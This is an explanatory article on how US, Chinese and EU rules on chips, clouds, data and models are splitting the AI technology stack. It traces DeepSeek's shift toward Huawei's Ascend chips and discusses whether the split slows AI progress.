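# Separate AI Technology Stacks in the United States, China and Europe, and Their Effect on the Pace of AI Development

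## What an AI technology stack is and what makes it split

An AI technology stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on, from the factories that make its chips to the application people use. Until about 2022, most developers worldwide built on roughly the same stack, which consisted of chips from the American company Nvidia and software written for them. In October 2022, the United States began to restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. China's government has since pressed Chinese companies to use domestic chips. The European Union has set its own rules on data and models and is looking for computing capacity that American companies do not control.

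A bloc is a country or group of countries under one set of rules on AI technology. The three blocs are China, the European Union, and the United States with its partners. Their rules push developers in each bloc towards separate hardware and software. Some observers expect this to slow AI progress everywhere, some expect it to slow progress only in China, and some think that rivalry will speed progress up.

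### The layers

*The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consultancy BCG, explains the stack by following a chatbot user's question through four layers. The application passes the question to a model, which generates an answer. The model runs in a cloud, meaning computers that a company rents out over the internet, and the cloud runs on specialised chips in data centres. Other sources divide the stack differently. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) also includes networking and data storage, and Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* describes considerable confusion, inside and outside government, about what the order's central term covers. Dividing the stack into seven layers makes it easier to see which layer a given rule affects.

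| Layer | What it supplies | American stack | Chinese stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Finished silicon | TSMC (in Taiwan) | SMIC |
| Chips | Arithmetic at high speed | Nvidia's Blackwell | Huawei's Ascend 950PR |
| Low-level software | Instructions that a particular chip can carry out | CUDA | CANN |
| Data centres | Buildings, power, networks and cloud services | Microsoft Azure | Alibaba Cloud |
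| Data | Text, images and code from which a model learns | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | WanJuan, a collection from Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Models | The trained system itself | OpenAI's GPT series | DeepSeek V4 |
| Applications | What the user sees | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's chatbot |

The "American" column is only partly American. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* therefore contrasts Huawei and SMIC with an "international team" of Nvidia and TSMC. According to Lang and colleagues, South Korea supplies about 80 per cent of the specialised memory that sits beside the chips.

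Europe depends on others at most layers. Its main strength is in chipmaking equipment, which sits below the stack. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC could not work without them. European developers mostly buy Nvidia's chips, write software for CUDA and rent from American clouds. Lang and colleagues put data-centre capacity at 12 gigawatts in the EU, 31 in China and over 50 in the United States at the end of 2025, including centres that do no AI work. Europe's leading model developer, the French company Mistral, had revenue about 2 per cent the size of OpenAI's in early 2026. One European response is the sovereign cloud, a cloud service that meets legal requirements to be located, owned or controlled locally.

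### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips at once. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek for tech advice*. A single copy of a model needs far fewer chips for inference, but a popular service runs many copies.

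Inference has two phases that make different demands on a chip. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole input, which takes a lot of arithmetic that the chip can do in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read from memory again for each new token, so decode depends most on memory speed and the links between chips, as TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* explains. A chip that is poor at prefill can therefore still be respectable at decode.

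The arithmetic is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip that does many of these multiplications at once. Some accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw video games (Cao, 2026, *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*). Others are custom chips with a narrower range of uses. American export rules grade accelerators by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000.

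An accelerator is idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this idle time by using stacks of memory chips, placed right beside the accelerator, that deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. A country that wants its own accelerators therefore needs a supply of HBM too.

In the software part of the stack, an AI researcher normally writes in a general framework such as PyTorch, and a lower layer turns each operation into instructions for the chip. That layer is CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) for Huawei's. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes CANN as a runtime, a library of ready-made operations, a compiler, and a library for communication between chips. The fastest code at this level consists of small programs called kernels, each of which performs one or a few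 operations in a way that suits the chip's memory and timing.

Kernels are hard to move from one type of chip to another. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei hardware, calls writing efficient kernels for Ascend "fundamentally different" from writing them in CUDA. The Ascend programmer writes scheduling logic for the host computer as well as code for the chip, and chooses block sizes, loop orders and buffers for several levels of on-chip memory. The team found this laborious enough to build an AI agent for the job.

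### How a rule on one layer reaches the others

If a government bans the sale of an accelerator chip to another country, laboratories there keep the chips they already have. They run into trouble when they need more and must buy a different make.

Their first task is to rewrite low-level code. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, documented this work while setting up two demanding inference jobs on a Huawei machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. In one, a DeepSeek model graded the answers of twenty other language models; in the other, a related model interpreted images. Neither job ran correctly until Yu had applied twelve patches to the software that connects a popular inference program to Ascend. Yu also had to turn off several features that raise speed, because they caused errors or crashes, and use a separate program to check every 30 seconds that the service was still running.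 Some faults were worse than crashes because they corrupted the output without warning.

Every new version of the software needs another round of patches, tuning and checks, which Yu calls a "portability tax". The study covers one machine, one line of software and two models. Yu chose the models partly because they strain the hardest features, so simpler models would probably give less trouble. Both jobs eventually worked, but the main expense was engineering effort, more than hardware.

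A laboratory that has done all this knows what the new chip is good at, and it designs its next model accordingly. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, gives a formula that shows how closely model and chip have to fit. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model: it consists of many sub-networks, or experts, and only a few of them work on any one token. The experts sit on different chips, which must therefore exchange data constantly. A chip can hide the time this takes behind its own arithmetic as long as

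C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

where C is the chip's peak rate of computation, B is the bandwidth of its links to other chips, V_comp is the amount of computation the model needs and V_comm the amount of data it has to send. For V4-Pro, the larger version, the right-hand side comes to 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte a second of link bandwidth is then enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second, and more bandwidth than that brings little. The left side of the inequality belongs to the chip and the right side to the model. A laboratory that loses access to one chip gets a new left side, which it cannot change, and can adapt the right.

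DeepSeek appears to have designed V4's architecture partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, as Shan et al. (2026) argue, writing for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek spread the experts of a later model, V4.1 Flash, over 64 cards instead of the previous 32 to exploit the optical links in Huawei's large systems.

A model with such a design needs data centres that hold the chip and tools that support it. Both came quickly for V4. Alibaba's and Tencent's clouds offered the model within hours of its release in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. TrendForce reports that several Chinese chipmakers supported it on the first day, which only Nvidia had done for earlier models. DeepSeek then gave away much of its own work. In September it published Ascend versions of its kernel and communication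 libraries, and in December it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Huawei chips. A Chinese company considering Ascend can now start from these and skip part of what Yu went through.

Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that each company could supply what the other lacks, since Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy as much computing power as it wants for its models. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, perhaps by 2027.

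By that stage, switching back would also cost money, because the engineers know CANN, the models suit Ascend, and the cloud providers have bought Huawei's machines. Lang and colleagues expect switching between stacks to become more expensive even where no law forbids it. Their forecast has had only one partial test so far. The American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China in January 2026, but CP24 (2026) reported in April that disputes over the terms in both countries had held up shipments. Because politics kept those chips out, the episode provides little evidence about whether Chinese laboratories would still have wanted to switch back.

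Portable programming tools also work against the split. DeepSeek writes most of its kernels in TileLang, a language that is not tied to one make of chip. A chipmaker adapts the TileLang compiler to its hardware once, and TileLang programs can then run on it, although the fastest ones still need tuning. As such tools improve, it becomes easier to leave a stack or return to it.

Rules can also split the stack at other layers. A law that keeps personal data inside a country forces a company to use a data centre there, with whatever chips are available there. Restrictions on models also divide the applications built on them. For example, Apple works with Alibaba on its AI features in China and with OpenAI elsewhere.

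### A partial separation

Under full separation, developers in one bloc would not use any layer of another bloc's stack. The stacks are still far from that point. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the company's share of the Chinese accelerator market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware, but that figure covers only current sales. It excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own and remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad.

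The South China Morning Post reported that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training when DeepSeek's V4 came out. Accounts of which chips trained V4 conflict. Lang and colleagues write that DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips for at least part of the training, while JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) repeats reports that it used Huawei's. According to Open Source For You's *75M Downloads Push DeepSeek's Open Source AI Into Chip War Territory*, an unnamed American official told Reuters before the release that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips inside China, possibly in breach of export controls. The American government enforces those controls, so it has an interest in the matter. DeepSeek probably used some Nvidia chips, but the public evidence does not show how much it relied on them. For inference, DeepSeek can use either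 company's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes that the code DeepSeek published in December runs on both Blackwell and Ascend.

Traffic in the other direction consists mainly of models. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines as models whose weights anyone may download, run and modify without going through the developer's own service. V4's weights come in standard formats that work with CUDA, so an American company can run the model on American chips. By Lang and colleagues' count, Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. DeepSeek's models have stayed among the most popular on international platforms, although many governments forbid their officials to use them. Downloads measure use only loosely, since one copy may serve millions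 of people or nobody. The division is thus deepest in chips and low-level software and shallowest in models, because model files are easy to move across borders.

### What a split can waste

The most obvious loss is in component quality. A developer who cannot buy from the best supplier buys from the next best. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. Shan and Patel report that Huawei copes by selling its accelerators in several grades and pairing weaker memory with weaker processors.

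A second stack also duplicates fixed costs. Designing a chip or a compiler costs about the same whether a thousand customers use it or a million. DeepSeek's engineers spent part of 2026 writing Ascend versions of libraries they already had for Nvidia.

Dividing orders and users gives each side less production experience. Factories learn to avoid defects by making chips in quantity, and programmers find bugs because customers run into them. Many of Yu's faults lay in combinations of features that are routine on CUDA but hardly anyone had yet tried on Ascend.

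A decline in the exchange of ideas is harder to observe. DeepSeek's report on V3 included suggestions for chip designers, and the investor Lee Kai-fu says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers for advice, though Lee did not say when. Before releasing V4, however, DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei but not to the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

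### Efficiency, a bloc's progress and the frontier

Losses like these do not necessarily slow the advance of AI. A less efficient stack may not slow progress in its own bloc, and slower progress in one bloc may not slow improvement in the world's best models.

A stack is less efficient if it yields less useful computation for the same money, electricity or labour. This raises costs but need not slow AI development. A bloc whose chips do half as much work per dollar can get the same computing power by spending twice as much. Better algorithms can also compensate for weaker hardware. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a laboratory with half the computing power of a rival but methods twice as efficient has the same effective compute. However, a bloc may not be able to spend more or invent better methods, and export controls are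 intended to prevent it from compensating in these ways.

A bloc's progress is the rate at which its own best models improve. The usual evidence is the lag between one bloc reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. DeepSeek-AI estimated that its own V4 was about three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning tests. A single estimate like this shows how far behind a bloc is, but not how fast it is improving. If the lag stays at six months, the follower is improving as fast as the leader. If it grows from six months to nine over a year, the follower has made nine months of the leader's progress in twelve, which is three quarters of the leader's pace. Progress in this sense also differs from adoption. JPMorganChase describes an American strategy that concentrates on the most capable models and a Chinese one that concentrates on putting good, cheap models to use everywhere.

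The world's best models, or frontier models, advance at the pace of the leading bloc. Poor chips in a trailing bloc do not directly slow them, so a rule could set Chinese laboratories back by a year without delaying the next record-breaking model. A split affects the frontier through its effects on the leader, which may lose export revenue and foreign ideas, or may work faster because a rival is close behind.

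## The American, Chinese and European rules on chips, data and models

Most of the rules that separate the stacks date from 2022 or later, and several are provisional. The United States issued most of its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect while the public is still commenting on them. China's controls on exporting AI models are still in draft, but companies must already register such exports. The European Union has binding laws on data and models, but its rules on sovereign clouds are still a bill.

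### American controls on chips and chipmaking

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which American technology needs an export licence. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), American companies have typically needed a licence since October 2022 to sell advanced computing chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The 2022 rule also covered chipmaking equipment.

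At first, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence only for chips that exceeded its limits on both computing performance and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. Since then, any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800 has needed a licence, and the H800 has about 15,800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more destinations, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, because it had seen Chinese buyers obtain chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. BIS said both sets of rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced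 chips.

A third round of American export controls, in December 2024, focused on chipmaking. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to more chipmaking tools, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs lists new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) among the rule's main changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added about 140 companies to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist.

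Much of this equipment and memory comes from outside the United States. BIS regulates it through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or machines. The 2024 version also covers foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that BIS presumes every chipmaking machine contains one, which brings practically all of the world's chipmaking equipment within the rule's reach. Companies from some allied countries have exemptions, but South Korea's memory makers face tighter restrictions.

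The Biden administration's last large step was the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with allowances that varied by country tier, and controlled the export of some closed models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

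In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to approved customers in China, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy to match, and it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 instead of presuming refusal. An analysis in National Law Review (2026) gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, about 36,000, so only the H200 qualifies for case-by-case review. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might get Blackwell too in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced.

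### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy H100 chips could apparently still rent access to them. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew through this business, and National Law Review describes Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as regularly among the top ten importers of American AI chips.

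BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Its main provision concerns companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP in total.

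An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold in H100s is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, though this is a modest amount of hardware for AI training. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, totaled about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. Chips at the threshold can perform at most 1.5 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second. Even at that speed, which no training run sustains, they would need more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure both American and Chinese regulators have used to identify very large training runs. The rule therefore covers rentals far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, including many that companies use to adapt models or serve them to customers.

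The repealed Diffusion Rule was looser on this point. It allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per customer per year without a licence.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so dividing chips among several sites does not avoid the threshold. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers computing power rented by intermediaries, meaning companies outside China that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to it.

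BIS relies on the chip sellers to enforce much of this. A seller must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns and controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs a licence for chips it already owns. Operators that were doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one.

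Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the parties report the arrangement to BIS. These programs only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video on a social media site. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content, so chatbots don't qualify. Data centres inside the United States are also outside the rule because their chips have never left the country, so on paper a Chinese company can still rent American chips there.

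To curb smuggling, BIS now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion. Shipments to American recipients are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to Holland & Knight, similar chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence except in transactions among approved companies. Chip factories outside China, such as TSMC's, need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own accelerator and have it made abroad.

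The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit authority over cloud access. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill for this purpose, but it has not become law. WilmerHale sees the lack of a new statute as a reason to doubt that BIS can impose every part of the rule. BIS argues that one part already existed. A 2023 rule forbade exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now reads those words as covering a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. Under that reading, operators who relied on the earlier advice may have been breaking the rules for three years.

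China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. A week later, it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals that American chipmakers need. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* describes this as restraint for now and adds that the rule's impact will depend on how thoroughly the US government enforces it. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented computing capacity could make up as much as a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

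### American limits on data transfers and Chinese models

The American rule on data, issued by the Department of Justice and in force since April 2025, bars Americans from selling bulk sensitive personal data to companies and people linked to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries. The threshold for "bulk" depends on the type of data. For instance, it is more than 100 people for genetic data and more than 10,000 for health or financial records. A company must meet federal security requirements before hiring a Chinese cloud provider or contractor with access to such data. The rule makes Chinese clouds and data-labelling companies harder for an American developer of medical AI, for example, to use, although it does not specifically mention model training.

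American limits on Chinese models apply mainly to government. In 2025 the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek, and several states barred it from state-owned devices. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 extended the ban to the whole Department of Defense. Private companies may still download and run Chinese open-weight models. Singh reports that policymakers have discussed restricting these models too, and that Chinese developers are worried about such restrictions.

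### Chinese rules on chips, data and public AI services

China has pressured chip buyers mostly through unpublished guidance. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the exact terms are unclear. A private company appears to have more freedom to choose chips for its own data centre than the operator of a state-funded one, although the regulator can still pressure it. Reuters also reported on 30 December 2025, again from unnamed sources, that an unpublished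 rule required chipmakers adding capacity to use at least 50 per cent domestically made equipment.

Under China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021, and detailed provisions of March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends certain data abroad. This applies to personal information on more than a million people in a year, to sensitive personal information on more than 10,000, and to any amount of "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Smaller transfers of personal information need a standard contract or certification, or are exempt. A foreign company that collects driving data in China, for example,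 may have to store the data and train its models on it there.

Models that serve the Chinese public must be registered. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep output within political limits, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt. The measures do not forbid foreign models, but a foreign developer would have to accept Chinese content rules and let Chinese authorities inspect its service. This helps explain why Apple turned to Alibaba for its Chinese AI features.

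### China's draft controls on exporting models

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) opened a consultation that ran until 15 November. China had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok.

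The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue* (2026), counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items. The bans cover sensitive technologies such as certain AI systems for writing malicious code and models trained on "core data", the most protected category of Chinese data. The licence requirements are commercially more important. The Straits Times reports that they cover technology for designing some advanced memory and for designing AI chips at 14 nanometres or finer, a measure of circuit size.

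Large models would need a licence if they meet any one of three tests, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026):

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- the model has "global leading capability", which means a place in the world's top ten.

The licence would cover weights, important intermediate versions of the model, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or inference.

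No Chinese model had reached the first test by October 2026. ChinaTalk cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four had passed the second, however, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen whose name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active for any one token. The gap between the tests comes from the mixture-of-experts design. A common approximation for training computation is

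C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. With N at 95 billion, a developer would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A Chinese laboratory can thus build one of the world's largest models by parameter count and stay far below the computing threshold, so for now the size test is the one that matters. Laboratories could also avoid it by keeping a model just under 2 trillion.

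The top-ten test is much vaguer. The draft doesn't specify a ranking, and a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, volume of use, safety or training efficiency. Since rankings often differ, almost any leading Chinese model could make the top ten in one of them.

Accounts of the draft differ on how important data relates to the size and ranking tests. The Straits Times links these tests to models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats important data as a separate ground for control, with its own exceptions. One exception applies if such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets several other conditions. The firm notes that these exceptions do not exempt a model from the other tests. Its reading, which makes the controls wider, is probably right because it is more detailed and agrees with ChinaTalk's.

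China's controls depend as much on how a model goes abroad as on its size. In CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry promised that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls, and that new open-source releases would get automatic licences more or less on filing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that foreign customers could keep using controlled models through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to a model. These forms of access do not transfer the model's weights.

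Under the Chinese draft, installing a controlled model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. If a Chinese company puts the model on its own cloud abroad, the ministry may license it automatically, Yicai (2026) reports. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia to serve customers in Asia may be affected by both the American and Chinese rules. Under the American rule, the company renting out the chips may need a licence to continue. Under the Chinese draft, the Chinese company may need one to load its weights onto those machines, since it does not own them. Neither government appears to have written its rule with the other's in mind, but together the rules make this ordinary commercial arrangement considerably harder.

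The catalogue changes do not appear to have become final by early December. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described them as a draft on 17 November, two days after the consultation closed, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, did the same. But the interim registration has been compulsory since 16 October. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it, and the ministry may add other cases. The duty covers deals already under way.

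ChinaTalk connects the ownership trigger with the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new system, the government could use export control to stop such a sale, wherever the company had moved. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant to include open-source releases and code shared within a company. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the range of activities that companies must register as still unsettled, so a cautious laboratory may delay a release that the ministry intends to allow.

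### European rules on data, models and clouds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted the use and transfer of personal data since May 2018. Companies may send personal data freely only to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. The United States qualifies only for transfers to companies that have joined a framework in place since 2023. China does not qualify, so a company that sends data there must rely on contracts and show that the contracts protect the data in practice. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data.

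The Italian order concerned DeepSeek's own service. An open-weight DeepSeek model on a server in Milan sends nothing to China, and its European operator can comply with the GDPR like any other company. European data law thus makes it easier to use downloaded Chinese weights than a Chinese API. China's draft controls require paperwork for transfers of weights but not for API access. If China stopped granting automatic licences for open-weight releases, European users would lose the easier of their two legal ways to use its best models.

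The AI Act regulates models directly, and its duties are the same wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. By the Epoch estimates above, the largest Chinese models would exceed this threshold but fall well short of China's own.

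The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act does distinguish between suppliers by nationality. The Commission put it forward on 3 June 2026, and European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 18 November. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to agree on a text before it becomes law. The bill would sort cloud services into four levels of independence from foreign powers. Public bodies would have to choose a level according to the sensitivity of their data and the importance of the task. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) sets out the conditions and the Commission's estimate of how often each level would apply:

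| Level | Main conditions | Share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; customer data and infrastructure normally in the EU; self-assessment | about 70% |
| 2 | As level 1, with an independent audit, technical support only from the EU, and safeguards against foreign access or disruption | 20% |
| 3 | As level 2, with EU citizens as staff and, with limited exceptions, no foreign control of the provider | 9% |
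| 4 | As level 3, with no foreign control at all, and proven control over critical software | 1% |

American companies hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. They could meet level 1 through European subsidiaries and probably level 2 with extra safeguards, so the bill would normally exclude them from only about a tenth of public-sector uses, though the share of spending may differ. The levels would not apply to private companies, but the bill would allow later rules to extend them to critical sectors such as energy. European Parliament Research reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, nevertheless consider the bill discriminatory. The bill does not require European accelerators, so even a level 4 cloud could run on Nvidia's chips.

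### Separation as an aim and as a side effect

The following table sets the three blocs' main rules side by side, with their status in early December 2026.

| Layer | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Licences for exports of tools and HBM to China; limits on foreign factories' work for unapproved designers (in force) | At least 50 per cent domestic equipment in new capacity (unpublished rule, reported) | Support for European factories under a second Chips Act (proposed) |
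| Chips | Licences for sales to China, case by case for the H200 (in force) | Pressure to buy domestic chips (unpublished guidance); licences to export advanced design technology (draft) | No limit on foreign chips |
| Data centres | Licences for remote access above 12 million TPP (in force, interim) | Domestic chips only in state-funded centres (reported guidance) | Four sovereignty levels for public buyers (proposed) |
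| Data | Limits on bulk personal data going to China and five other countries (in force) | Security assessments for large or sensitive transfers (in force) | GDPR limits on transfers (in force) |
| Models | Bans on DeepSeek in parts of government (in force) | Registration of public services (in force); export registration (in force) and licences (draft) | Duties on general-purpose models (in force) |

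China's pressure on chip buyers is the clearest case of a government seeking separation. The Chinese government wants companies to stop depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and it presses them to avoid even the American chips that Washington is willing to sell. The upper two levels of the European cloud bill serve a similar purpose on a much smaller scale. American bans on DeepSeek also deliberately separate government users from Chinese models, but they do not apply to the rest of the market.

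American chip controls aim instead to limit China's computing power without prompting it to develop a substitute. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* quotes the government's press release on the December 2024 rules, which gave the goal as limiting China's "ability to indigenize the production of advanced technologies". A complete Chinese stack is close to the opposite of that goal, but the controls encourage one because laboratories that cannot buy from Nvidia become customers for Huawei. The H200 approval makes sense as an attempt to reduce this side effect by keeping Chinese developers on American hardware, even though it gives them more computing power.

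The data laws and the AI Act separate markets mostly as a side effect. The GDPR protects privacy, and the AI Act's duties apply to European developers as well as foreign ones. Both laws can still split the market if a foreign company decides that compliance costs more than its European customers are worth. China requires public AI services to register mainly to control speech, though the requirement also shelters domestic developers from foreign competition. The American rule on bulk data is closer to deliberate separation because it targets particular countries.

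The purpose of Announcement 48 is harder to determine. The commerce ministry presents it as a safety measure aimed at no particular country, and the bans on technology for cyberattacks fit that description. The licences for model weights and chip designs fit better with ChinaTalk's explanation that China wants to protect valuable technology and influence who gets it. The automatic licences suggest that the government wants to keep the foreign following that open models have won for Chinese developers, but it could withdraw those licences quickly. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models.

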